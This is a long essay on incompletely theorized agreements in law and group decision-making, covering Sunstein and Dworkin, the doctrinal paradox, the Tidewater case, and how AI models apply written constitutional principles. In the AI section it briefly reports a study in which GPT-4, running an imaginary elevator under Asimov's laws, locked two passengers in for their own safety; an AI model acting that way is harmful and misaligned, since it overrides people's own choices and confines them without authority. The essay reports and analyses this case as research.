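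An open text can hide a disagreement from the people who sign it. Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty failed by about a percentage point, and the wording of the question left real doubt about what a "yes" would have authorized. If it had passed, the winners might have discovered that they had voted for different things. Canada's Parliament later gave the House of Commons the power to judge in advance whether such a question is clear. But a text can postpone a dispute without hiding it. The South African negotiators knew exactly what they had left out, and drafters can record the open questions so that later readers are not surprised by them.

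Vague text also gives power to whoever applies it. Most South Africans probably supported the death penalty in 1995, but the Court said that public opinion could not decide the matter. Defenders reply that judges must publish reasons and follow precedent, that agencies must answer to courts, and that a legislature can amend a text when it dislikes the reading. Amendment is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the disagreement that led the drafters to choose vague words will often prevent agreement on clearer ones.

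### Written principles for AI models

Companies that train AI models now write principles of this kind. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and those judgments become a training signal. One principle asks for the answer that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept that principle, but a model must then interpret it for a question about tax law.

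Anthropic once asked the public to write principles for training an AI model. About 1,000 Americans submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The organizers kept the statements that won support across opinion groups and rewrote them in the form the training required. A model then applied the reworded statements.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When told of a deadly epidemic outside, the model locked two passengers in for their own safety.

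To measure the problem, they turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules of the form "Your response must...". They used five open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta to judge whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the verdicts were not unanimous in more than half the conversations. For two of those, one about recognizing universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was more than 85 percent.

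Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently found compliance 87 percent of the time, all five would agree in only half the conversations, though any two would agree in 77 percent. Also, the original principles were used to choose the better of two answers, while the reworded ones are used to decide whether a single answer passes. Judges may have the same idea of equality but disagree about whether a recipe for lentil soup meets the requirement that it "clearly recognize a right to universal equality," because they differ only about what to do with a rule that has no bearing on the case.

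The rewording experiment supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues had a single model judge answers under twelve instructions for interpreting a rule, such as reading it narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. They replaced a requirement to "discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelties with a requirement not to "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule. Most of the seven people who checked the revision saw no substantial change in meaning, but a model that opposes torture and a model that merely doesn't endorse it could behave quite differently when a user asks about it.

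In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) chose much harder cases. They started from a list of 3,307 values and generated requests that bring two of them into conflict, such as a request for a one-sided sales pitch to a company's board. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and had each judge whether OpenAI models' responses complied.

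Across 5,000 responses, Claude found a problem with 48 percent, o3 with 36 percent and Gemini with 37 percent. Pairs of judges agreed between 68 and 77 percent of the time. Judges who flagged 40 percent of responses at random would agree 52 percent of the time, so an average of 72 percent is about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is what the reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 measures.

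One of the disputed responses gave a parent a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods. Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. Both judges accepted that answers should be accurate, but they disagreed about whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate. Richardson would say the principle is missing a clause that settles this question.

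Some disagreement has nothing to do with rival interpretations, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured this. They had models say which of two answers a given principle favored. Different models agreed on about 73 percent of these votes, and one model agreed with itself across repeated runs on about 81 percent. So changing the judge does matter, but most of the disagreement would remain if one model did all the judging. (It may still be the principle's fault. A model may waver because the words really don't settle the matter.)

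Principles also conflict, and a list of them doesn't settle which should take priority. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, describe a tired user who asks for medical advice. An annotator, the person or model that labels answers for training, may have been told to favor accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance. The annotator's own ranking of the three then determines which answer is preferred. Buyl and colleagues found that annotators of existing training data had a great deal of this discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, concludes that the annotators hold the real power of decision. Like the South African judges, they decide how principles apply to a case, but they usually leave only a label rather than a signed opinion.

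A company can respond by applying Richardson's method on a large scale and writing much longer definitions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how Cisco replaced paragraph-long definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime with documents full of rulings on borderline cases. The harassment document is over 300 lines long. When models disagree about a conversation, an AI system traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and drafts a fix, which a human accepts or rejects.

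With the short definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long ones, most of the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3. (These rates are low partly because most conversations are plainly harmless.) On a separate set of 392 test conversations, three models and three people applied the same long documents:

| Category | Not unanimous, people (per 1,000) | Not unanimous, models (per 1,000) |
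|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Nonviolent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The large gap on nonviolent crime arose partly because people filed a conversation under one category when several applied.

These impressive results show that much of the inconsistency in the earlier studies was avoidable, but they don't show that anyone outside Cisco agrees with the rulings. Somebody had to decide, for example, that abuse in fiction with no real target is not harassment. People who would all have signed the paragraph might well refuse to sign the 300 lines, and a company can ignore their refusal in a way that constitutional negotiators can't. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) doubts that telling a model to be "just" gives it much guidance, and instead proposes supplementing the principles with human decisions about particular cases, drawn from a range of cultures.

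### What each pattern settles

Agreeing on a verdict settles the case but can postpone wider questions. The marsh survives whatever the commissioners later decide about snails, but they still have to decide what else deserves protection. When people agree only on a formula, they leave the cases open but settle part of how to argue about them. After 1993, for example, nobody in South Africa could defend hanging in court without explaining how it was compatible with a right to life.

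Accepting a formula is easy, as the defenders of "separate but equal" showed, so it is no better evidence of a shared concept than a single unanimous vote. The disputes that follow are more informative. The two ecologists who disagreed about whether sedges would hold the bank could settle their dispute by planting sedges, so their different votes are no reason to doubt that they share a concept. But if the two sides of the affirmative action debate agreed on every fact about a university's admissions and still disagreed about whether its policy treats applicants equally, no experiment could settle their dispute. They might still agree that a law barring Black citizens from juries violates equality, and the more such clear cases they agree on, the more plausible it is that they hold two conceptions of one concept.

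## Should judges leave theory out? Sunstein, Dworkin and their critics

Sunstein thinks judges should usually decide cases on narrow grounds and leave large theories of liberty or equality alone. Dworkin replied that no judge can promise to do that. They argued about it through the 1990s, and by the end it was unclear how much they still disagreed about.

Sunstein's arguments don't all support the same advice. Chérot (2016), in *Éloge de la théorie*, reconstructs the exchange and explains that Dworkin replied by distinguishing three of a judge's tasks. They are judgment, or working out which result she thinks is right; coordination, or deciding whom to join so that the court can produce a decision; and exposition, or giving the court's formal reasons. Dworkin accepted that incomplete theorizing is often wise in coordination and exposition, but he objected to telling a judge to keep theory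 out of her own judgment. So an argument that applies only to groups of judges, or only to the text they publish, doesn't count against Dworkin.

### Agreeing with colleagues and writing for the public

Sunstein's most familiar argument for leaving theory out is that divided courts have to reach results. If nine justices had to agree on the foundations of free speech before deciding a free speech case, they would decide very few. The argument doesn't apply to a judge sitting alone, who doesn't need colleagues to agree.

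Dworkin took this advice himself. In 1997 the US Supreme Court considered whether terminally ill patients have a right to a doctor's help in dying, and he and five other philosophers submitted a joint brief in favor. One was Rawls, and another was the libertarian Robert Nozick, who had spent much of a book attacking Rawls's theory of justice. The brief said openly that its signers differed on many questions of public morality. (The Court unanimously ruled the other way.)

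But judges can agree on a result without agreeing to a shallow opinion, as the South African judges did in the death penalty case. When judges write separately, though, the court doesn't give everyone else a single text to follow, and sometimes that matters a great deal. Chérot mentions *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated public schools, in which all nine justices signed one short opinion. It didn't settle which conception of racial equality the Constitution requires, and Americans still argue about that. Unanimity was probably worth it anyway, because a split decision would have encouraged Southern resistance.

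Sunstein also argues that people show respect by not attacking each other's deepest commitments unnecessarily. A lone judge has some reason to care about this too, since citizens with many different commitments will read her opinion. But this is a reason to write modestly, and she could still think the matter through to its foundations before writing. Silence also isn't always respectful. Someone who loses a case on religious freedom may prefer a court that takes the religious claim seriously and rejects it to one that avoids mentioning it.

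A related argument is that people who lose a case lose less when judges leave theory out. As Berg (2019) restates it in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, their fundamental theories often have not been ruled invalid. The argument applies as much to a single judge's opinions as to a group's.

The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Masterpiece Cakeshop* is a fair test of narrow rulings. A Colorado baker had refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The Court ruled for him because state officials had shown hostility to his religion, and it left open whether bakers may generally refuse. The narrow ruling meant that the couple lost much less than they might have, but it also prolonged the dispute. The baker was soon in court again over a different cake, and that case ended in 2024 on a procedural ground. The Court decided much of the wider question in 2023, in a case about a website designer.

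### Thinking alone

Some of Sunstein's arguments do apply to a judge's own thinking, even if she has no colleagues.

One argument for leaving theory out is that the law serves plural values. Any theory that reduces free speech or contract to a single value will be too crude, so a judge who adopts one will get cases wrong. This is a good argument against single-valued theories, but a theory can include several values. A judge who thinks free speech protects both democracy and personal autonomy still has to decide what to do when they conflict, and recognizing both doesn't help her do that. Dworkin and Sunstein do differ here, because Dworkin believed that our values, properly understood, support one another.

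A stronger argument for leaving theory out is that judges have limited time and ability, at least for a trial judge with hundreds of cases and no training in philosophy. If she tries to derive each result from a theory of justice, she will be slow and often wrong. The argument is weaker for the US Supreme Court, which hears about sixty cases a year and chooses nearly all of them. It also holds only if judges who are bad at theory are better at something else, such as comparing cases.

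That assumption matters for the argument from precedent. Judges have to treat many past decisions as fixed, including some that they think are mistaken, and this is easier for someone who reasons from case to case than for someone with an ambitious theory. But a precedent doesn't announce how far it extends. A review of Dworkin's later essays in The New York Review of Books gives an example from family law. Suppose an earlier court has held that judges may not assume a mother's care is always best and must compare the particular mother with the particular father. A new case comes up between a mother and a former stepfather. May the judge simply prefer the mother? The cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so she has to decide which resemblances matter, and that is a value judgment. (It needn't be a very grand one.)

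Finally, Sunstein thinks incomplete theorizing leaves room for moral change. A court that adopts a full theory of equality may bind later courts to the prejudices of its own time. In 1873 the Supreme Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a license to practice law because she was a woman. The majority ruled on the technical ground that admission to a state bar is not a privilege of national citizenship. Justice Joseph Bradley, in a concurrence joined by two others, offered a theory that women's natural destiny was to be wives and mothers. Because he was not writing for the Court, later judges who wanted to treat women as equals did not have to overrule his theory.

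The example supports Sunstein, but the majority's modest opinion did not help Bradwell. People have also often used theories to bring about moral change, as some abolitionists did by arguing from natural rights. And a stated theory is easier to attack than an unstated assumption. The argument shows that courts should be slow to make a theory binding, but not that judges should do without one.

### Judges' weak democratic standing

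American federal judges are unelected and hold office for life. Sunstein argues that developing large theories of the right and the good is therefore a task for democratic politics. His argument applies to both lone judges and groups of judges.

Dworkin thought the argument confused the question of how anyone should work out what the law requires with the question of who should have the final word. Chérot labels these adjudication and jurisdiction. If judges have too much power, Dworkin said, the honest remedy is to take some away, for instance by letting Congress interpret the constitutional limits on its own authority. Congress would then face the same moral questions. He also found it mysterious how a democracy could develop large theories if judges never helped to identify those already implicit in its laws.

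The charge of confusion is hasty. Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, another American law professor, later argued that choosing a method of interpretation requires asking who will use it and how well. Chérot treats this as the same mistake, but people often choose methods this way. A hospital may forbid trainee surgeons to attempt an operation that its best surgeon should perform, and that doesn't mean its theory of surgery is false.

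Dworkin's better argument is that a judge who strikes down a statute in two paragraphs uses as much power as one who does it with forty pages of philosophy. If the worry is that judges take too many decisions away from voters, the width of their rulings matters more than the depth.

Dworkin also doubted that legislatures would hold the moral debates that judges were supposed to leave to them. He complained that pressure groups and single-issue alliances often dominate Congress and keep major moral debates, such as the one over gun control, from starting. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson replied that he was comparing judges at their best with legislators at their worst.

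### Hercules and the drug makers

Dworkin's ideal judge, Hercules, has unlimited time and ability. Before deciding a case about a defective drug, he would read all the relevant precedents in injury, contract and regulatory law. He would look for the principles that fit most of them and best justify them morally. He would also need a theory of why judges should defer to past decisions, to know how much weight to give each one.

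Critics found this absurd as advice to real judges, and in a way Dworkin agreed. In a 1997 lecture published as "In Praise of Theory", he said that Hercules works from the outside in and could construct a theory of the whole legal system before hearing his first case, while ordinary lawyers work from the inside out. They start with a problem, use the nearest settled rule, and move to wider principles only when something forces them to.

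In conceptual ascent, people turn to more abstract principles because narrow reasons conflict or run out. Dworkin called this "justificatory ascent" and argued that nobody can rule it out in advance. In his view, to claim that the law gives someone a right is to claim that the principles that best justify past decisions support it. Another lawyer can always try to show that the principle behind the claim conflicts with a wider one needed to justify some other part of the law. Usually nobody tries, or the attempt fails. But judges can't know beforehand which case will bring a successful challenge, so they can't adopt a rule to stop at a certain level of abstraction.

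Dworkin's favorite example concerns women who developed cancer from a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. (It is based on a California case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, in which the plaintiffs were daughters whose mothers had taken the drug.) Many companies had sold identical pills, and a woman couldn't show which company's pills she had taken, so each company said she had no claim against it.

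The California court allowed plaintiffs to recover from each company according to its share of the market. Suppose 1,000 women each suffered $100,000 of harm, and one company sold 30 percent of the pills. It probably caused about 300 of the cancers, or $30 million of harm. Under the market-share rule it pays $30,000 to each of the 1,000 women, whereas under the older rule it pays nothing. The $30 million total matches the harm it probably caused, though about 700 of the women it pays took another company's pills.

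Two principles conflict here. The first is that nobody should pay for an injury they have not been shown to cause, and the second is that those who profit from a risky enterprise should bear some of its costs. In Dworkin's view, as The New York Review of Books explains it, the judge has to ask whether the law relies on the second principle elsewhere and whether the market-share rule is a plausible application of it. The judge can't reject the rule just because it is new, since most negligence law was once new.

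The court's decision is awkward for both men. It reasoned that, between an innocent plaintiff and negligent manufacturers, the manufacturers should bear the cost. This is a low-level principle, which someone who wants to deter careless companies can accept as readily as someone who thinks wrongdoers owe compensation. So the court decided the case without anything like Hercules's theory. But it split four to three, and its principle left unclear how far the new rule went. Lawyers later tried to apply market-share liability to lead paint, which was sold in varying formulas over many decades, and most courts refused. A judge can't explain why pills are different without saying something about why causation matters.

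Flag burning, another of Dworkin's examples, shows the same thing in constitutional law. A burning flag doesn't obviously give voters information or arguments. That matters if free speech exists to supply them, but hardly matters if it exists because government must let citizens express their own convictions. When the Supreme Court protected flag burning in 1989, by five votes to four, the majority included both William Brennan, its leading liberal, and Antonin Scalia, who read the Constitution by its original meaning. They could agree that government may not ban an idea because people find it offensive. But Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought the flag was a unique symbol that government could protect without suppressing any idea. Answering him requires explaining why the agreed principle has no exception for flags, and that means appealing to more abstract principles.

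### A presumption, not a taboo

Sunstein had already conceded in *Legal Reasoning and Political Conflict* (1996) that judges cannot decide some cases at all, or cannot decide them well, without a fair amount of theory. He added that there should be "no taboo" on using a good theory if one is available and judges can be persuaded of it. His claims for incomplete theorizing were only presumptions.

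Dworkin replied that he too wanted judges to move to wider principles only when they had a special reason. Chérot largely agrees that the gap between the two narrows here, and thinks Sunstein's remaining distinctions don't hold up. Sunstein said, for example, that lawyers should use analogies and mid-level principles instead of philosophy. Dworkin answered that "analogy without theory is blind", because lawyers need theory to decide which similarities count. And since the levels are relative, the term "mid-level" doesn't settle how general a principle they should use.

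Some disagreement remains. In 1995 Sunstein denied that Hercules reveals the hidden structure of ordinary legal judgment. He thought real judges do something different in kind, not just a hurried version of what Hercules would do. This dispute is partly about what law is, and it need not affect many cases.

A presumption can affect cases, though. Suppose the closest precedents favor upholding a statute, but a judge is about 60 percent confident in a theory of free speech, the best she has, which implies that the statute is unconstitutional. Dworkin would tell her to decide according to her best view of the law as a whole. That view includes reasons to respect precedent, but once she has weighed them, she shouldn't discount her conclusion again merely because it is theoretical. Sunstein would tell her that judges' theories are wrong more often than judges think, and that 60 percent confidence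 isn't enough to strike down the statute. The two would agree on what she should do if she were 99 percent sure or had no theory.

The dispute between Sunstein and Dworkin depends partly on the empirical question of how reliable judges are when they theorize compared with when they don't. Neither had good evidence about that.

### Agreeing on a mistake

People who reach the same conclusion from different starting points can all be wrong. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had labeled feeble-minded. The vote was eight to one, and the majority included the conservative William Howard Taft and the progressive Louis Brandeis. In an opinion a few pages long, Oliver Wendell Holmes relied on an analogy to compulsory vaccination. He wrote that the principle behind it also covers sterilization, but he hardly considered whether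 the two are alike in the ways that matter.

The justices in Buck v. Bell were themselves influenced by a theory, which complicates the case's apparent support for Dworkin. Eugenics was an ambitious account of heredity and social welfare that many educated people believed. A Court more inclined to theorize might have reached the same result in a longer opinion. A judge who asked what the state may do to a person's body might have saved Buck from sterilization, as might one who distrusted eugenics because it was grand and new.

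The courts also heard little from her side. Her lawyer had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilize her, and he put up a feeble defense. The marsh commissioners, too, might have found agreement harder with a member who cared mainly about housing. Sunstein can correctly reply that fully theorized agreements can also leave people out, but a published theory at least gives the excluded person reasons to dispute, which a bare "Permit refused" does not.

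Unexplained decisions also give people little notice. A second developer who reads only "permit refused" can't tell whether to buy the marsh next door. If the commissioners publish their low-level principle, he at least knows to look for a rare plant and another site. More theory won't necessarily help him further. One objection to Dworkin in The New York Review of Books is that different judges who honestly look for the morally best reading of the law will find different ones, so people can't know whose moral views they will face in court. For someone planning a building, a clear, shallow rule is usually better than no explanation or a philosophical one.

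A more philosophical objection is that the preference for incomplete theorizing is itself a theory about courts, democracy and respect. Sunstein could easily grant this. People might support judicial modesty for different reasons, some because they distrust judges and others because they like speed, so support for it could rest on an incompletely theorized agreement. But judicial modesty isn't neutral, because someone who believes that abortion kills a child, or that banning it enslaves women, has no reason to think that a court respects everyone by leaving the question for later.

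### Sunstein's second thoughts

By 2008, Sunstein was using "minimalism" to mean decisions that are both narrow and shallow. In "Beyond Judicial Minimalism," published that year, he still thought such decisions often reduce the burden of deciding and the damage from mistakes, leave room for democratic debate, and express respect. But he stressed, more than in his earlier work, that in many cases they do none of these things.

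A narrow ruling may save the Supreme Court work by shifting it to others. Suppose a clear rule would take the justices an extra month to write, but without it 500 trial judges each spend three days working out what the law is. The justices save a month, while the trial judges together spend more than four years. The trial judges may also make more mistakes than the justices would have. Unpredictable law also makes it harder for people to plan.

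Broad rulings based on explicit principles can also serve democracy. In the 1960s, the Supreme Court required legislative districts across the country to have roughly equal populations, relying on a principle of political equality. A cautious Court, deciding state by state, would have left many voters underrepresented for years. The legislatures that could have fixed the problem benefited from it.

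These limits bring Sunstein closer to Dworkin's results, since both now favor theory when there is a good enough reason for it, but they differ on what counts as a good reason. Sunstein compares the likely drawbacks of a narrow and an ambitious ruling, given the people who will have to apply it. Dworkin finds the reason in the legal argument itself, when a challenge has exposed a conflict that the judge can't honestly ignore.

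### Using the idea to plan a better society

Berg applies Sunstein's idea to a different question, that of how a divided society can make lasting progress. Some philosophers think we need a picture of an ideally just society to aim at. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that people will never agree on a complete picture, and that they can recognize famine or torture as unjust without one.

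Berg thinks that Sen is right about the disagreement but that we still need an ideal to aim at, because of what economists call the problem of second best. If the ideal has several parts that work together, having some of them may be worse than having none. Someone who wants pasta with sauce and cheese but has no pasta would do better with a burrito than with a bowl of sauce and cheese. A society that fixes one visible problem after another can make the same mistake with its schools and pensions.

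She proposes collecting concrete features that people agree an ideal society would have, such as universities that do medical research, and then working out how they fit together. When people disagree about a feature, they can try analogies, evidence, or coherence with what they have already accepted. On racial segregation, for instance, they could point out that separate facilities have never been equal in practice. They should try a little conceptual ascent only if all this fails.

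Berg is optimistic about how much people agree. One study found that 88 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats supported Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, and polls have found several features of Obamacare more popular than the law as a whole. But people agree much more easily on a list of good things than on which to give up when money runs short, and they have to set such priorities to fit the features together. Berg admits that the resulting ideal will have gaps, perhaps on major questions of racial, gender or economic justice. She also admits that it isn't guaranteed to be correct and may favor the status quo.

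Her best example is same-sex marriage. In the 1990s Americans probably could not have agreed to include it in their ideal, but they might have agreed on civil unions. She thinks this would have been a useful mistake that pointed in the right direction. That seems plausible in hindsight, but at the time nobody could have known from the agreement alone whether civil unions would lead to marriage or whether people would settle for them.

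### Coalitions on AI policy

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, two AI governance researchers, proposed an incompletely theorized agreement for their own field. The field had divided into people concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people concerned with the long-term dangers of much more powerful systems. Stix and Maas suggested that the two groups keep their own outlooks but cooperate on policies both had reason to want, such as protecting public debate from manipulation.

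This is a proposal about coordination, so Dworkin's objection doesn't apply, and neither does much of Sunstein's case for judicial modesty. A coalition has no precedents to follow, leaves the decision to governments, and mainly needs people to sign.

Stating the wrong rationale can prevent that. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of the industry publicly attacked it. They wanted regulation too, but they thought the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the people companies were already harming.

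The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, was much shorter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. Under the statement, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. A brief preamble listed worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost dignity to national security and human extinction, without ranking them.

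The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who fear that people will lose control of such systems. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Prince Harry and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

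In March 2026 the institute's allies published a longer Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Bannon and Rice signed. It repeats the demand for a prohibition and adds others, including legal accountability for AI companies and limits on the concentration of power. In the terms used for court decisions, the agreement has become wider but not much deeper. Some of the additions are also incompletely specified, since a populist and a former Democratic official may disagree about whose power is too concentrated.

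No government with a leading AI company has enacted the prohibition, and the companies have kept building more capable models. This is a disappointment for the signatories, but it also means they have not had to face the question most likely to divide them, which is what to do if scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely. Signatories who worried only about losing control would then have little reason left to object. Those who think such machines would take away people's work or dignity would have as much reason as before, but could rely only on the requirement of public support.

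## What a shared verdict proves when the reasons conflict

People who sign a joint statement can avoid judging each other's reasons. Judges on a divided court usually can't, because they publish opinions saying which arguments they accept and reject. Readers can count the votes on each argument as well as on the result, and the counts may not match. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), five of the nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a statute, although a majority rejected each of the two arguments for it.

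The case was about whether people from Washington, D.C., may bring ordinary contract disputes to federal court. Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts hear these disputes if they are "between Citizens of different States", and Chief Justice John Marshall had decided in the early 1800s that the District of Columbia isn't a state in this sense. In 1940 Congress passed a law opening the federal courts to the District's citizens anyway. An insurance company chartered in the District relied on that law to sue a Virginia company in a federal court in Maryland.

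Justice Robert Jackson thought that Marshall was right about the word "State" but that it didn't matter, because Article I gives Congress complete power to govern the District, which he thought included providing its residents with a court. Congress had already let bankruptcy trustees bring claims under state law in federal courts. Justice Wiley Rutledge disagreed on both points. He thought Congress couldn't use Article I to get around the limits in Article III, but that those limits didn't exclude District residents, since "State" sometimes includes the District elsewhere in the Constitution. For example, the Sixth Amendment promises a jury "of the State" where the crime took place, and defendants in Washington get one. The four dissenters rejected both justices' arguments. Justice Felix Frankfurter asked why, if Congress could use Article I to give the courts extra work, it couldn't also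 make them give it legal advice.

| Justices | Does Article I allow it? | Is the District a "State" under Article III? | Is the statute valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson, Black, Burton | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | No | No | No |
| Total (yes–no) | 3–6 | 2–7 | 5–4 |

Six justices agreed with the Virginia company on the first question and seven on the second, but it still lost. The two groups in the majority also disagreed sharply with each other. Rutledge wrote that if he had shared Jackson's reading of Article III, he would have voted against the statute. He also objected to Jackson's theory more strongly than he would have to a ruling that reaffirmed Marshall's.

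### The doctrinal paradox

Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of adjudication ignore how appeal courts decide as groups. In *The One and the Many* (1993), they examined the doctrinal paradox, a problem that only groups have. Their standard example, repeated in *The Many as One* (2004), is a contract case in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

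| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons well, but the defendant wins two to one if the court counts votes on the conclusion, and loses if it counts votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results. *Tidewater* reverses this pattern because the statute needed only one good argument, whereas the plaintiff in the contract case needs both premises.

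The paradox arises because the majorities are made up of different people. A and C think there was a contract, A and B think the defendant broke it, and only A believes both. Likewise, only the four dissenters in *Tidewater* rejected both arguments.

Everyone in a group can agree on a verdict even when the majority view on each premise supports the opposite one. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. The first worker doubts that the guard would work, the second that the danger is serious, and the third that the loss is bearable. All three vote no, each for a different reason, although each premise has a two-to-one majority behind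 it.

### Why a better voting rule won't help

It's natural to blame majority voting, but List and Pettit proved that a much larger class of rules has the same problem. They consider rules that turn members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of judgments for the group, and they ask for three things:

- The rule must work for every combination of judgments that rational members could hold. They call this universal domain.
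- It must not matter who holds which opinions, so the group's judgments stay the same if two members swap theirs. This is anonymity.
- The rule must treat all propositions alike. If the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or neither, and it must respond to the same pattern of support in the same way every time. This is systematicity.

Suppose the questions include whether each of two separate propositions is true and whether both are. According to the theorem, no rule that meets these conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the group never accepts both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

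The proof for a court of three is short. In the contract case, two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two deny that there was both a contract and a breach. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three of these propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach. It then follows that there was a contract, which the court has just declined to accept. (For larger odd-numbered groups, List and Pettit add members in pairs who cancel each other out. In even-numbered groups, a tie is enough to cause the trouble.)

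A group can therefore guarantee consistent positions only by giving up another requirement. It could give up anonymity by letting one member decide, or completeness by taking a position only when a large enough majority supports it. With three connected questions, requiring more than two-thirds always prevents a contradiction. Under that rule the *Tidewater* Court could have declared, by seven votes to two, that the District isn't a state, but it couldn't have ruled on whether the statute was valid, which it had to do to resolve the case.

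Or the group could hope that its members' opinions fall into a suitable order. List showed that majority voting gives consistent judgments in an odd-numbered group if its members can stand in a row so that, on every question, the people who say yes are all at one end. The group's judgments then match those of the person in the middle. The *Tidewater* justices can't form such a row. Jackson's group would have to stand at one end because of the first question and Rutledge's at the other because of the second. The dissenters would then stand between them, so the majority on the outcome would not all be at one end.

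The remaining option is to give up systematicity by voting on some questions and deducing the answers to the others. One such rule is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2012) insists that the doctrinal paradox differs from List and Pettit's problem, and that most later theory grew out of the second. The difference matters for courts because List and Pettit's theorem treats a verdict as one more proposition on which a group might contradict itself. But a verdict also decides who pays whom, so a court may have good reason to treat it differently from the premises.

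### Premises or conclusions

American appeal courts normally count votes on the result. This respects each judge's own view of who should win, but it can leave the court without an explanation that most of its members accept. In *Tidewater*, the Virginia company lost even though no majority had rejected any one of its arguments.

David Post and Steven Salop argued for voting issue by issue in "Rowing Against the Tidewater" (1992). If Rutledge and Murphy had treated the vote on the word "State" as binding, they would have had no argument left for the statute, and the Court would have struck it down by six votes to three. The Court would then have had a coherent explanation, but two justices would have voted to strike down a law they thought was valid. Under the same rule, the three workers would have to buy a safety guard that none of them thinks is worth the money.

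Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose that each of three judges is right 70 percent of the time about whether there was a contract, and also about whether there was a breach, and that all their mistakes are independent. The court then reaches the correct result this often:

| What actually happened | Voting on premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach (liable) | 61% | 49% |
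| Only one of the two (not liable) | 83% | 89% |
| Neither (not liable) | 95% | 98% |

Voting on premises is much better for plaintiffs who deserve to win, because a judge who makes a mistake on one question can still vote correctly on the other. Voting on the conclusion gives slightly more protection to defendants who did nothing wrong, so a criminal court might reasonably prefer it.

Voting on premises also requires agreement about what the premises are. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. A worker who is sure that the safety guard is a waste of money might reason backwards and conclude that the danger can't be very serious. Judges can also exploit the method. In the contract case, Judge B could get the result he wants by pretending to doubt the breach as well.

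Kornhauser and Sager suggest that judges who notice the paradox should discuss it and take a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges should consider, among other things, whether the result or the reasons matter more in the case, how serious the consequences are, and what lower courts need. A metavote is better than using one method out of habit, but the judges will usually know by then which side wins under each method, and can vote for the one that gives the result they want. In *Tidewater*, the five justices who wanted to uphold the statute could have won the metavote this way.

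### Agreeing because people disagree twice

The members of the *Tidewater* majority disagreed with each other about the law, but as far as the opinions show, they didn't want opposite outcomes. People who do want opposite outcomes can also vote the same way if they have opposite beliefs about what will happen.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can back down, and if neither does, one will die. They go ahead because each is confident he will win.

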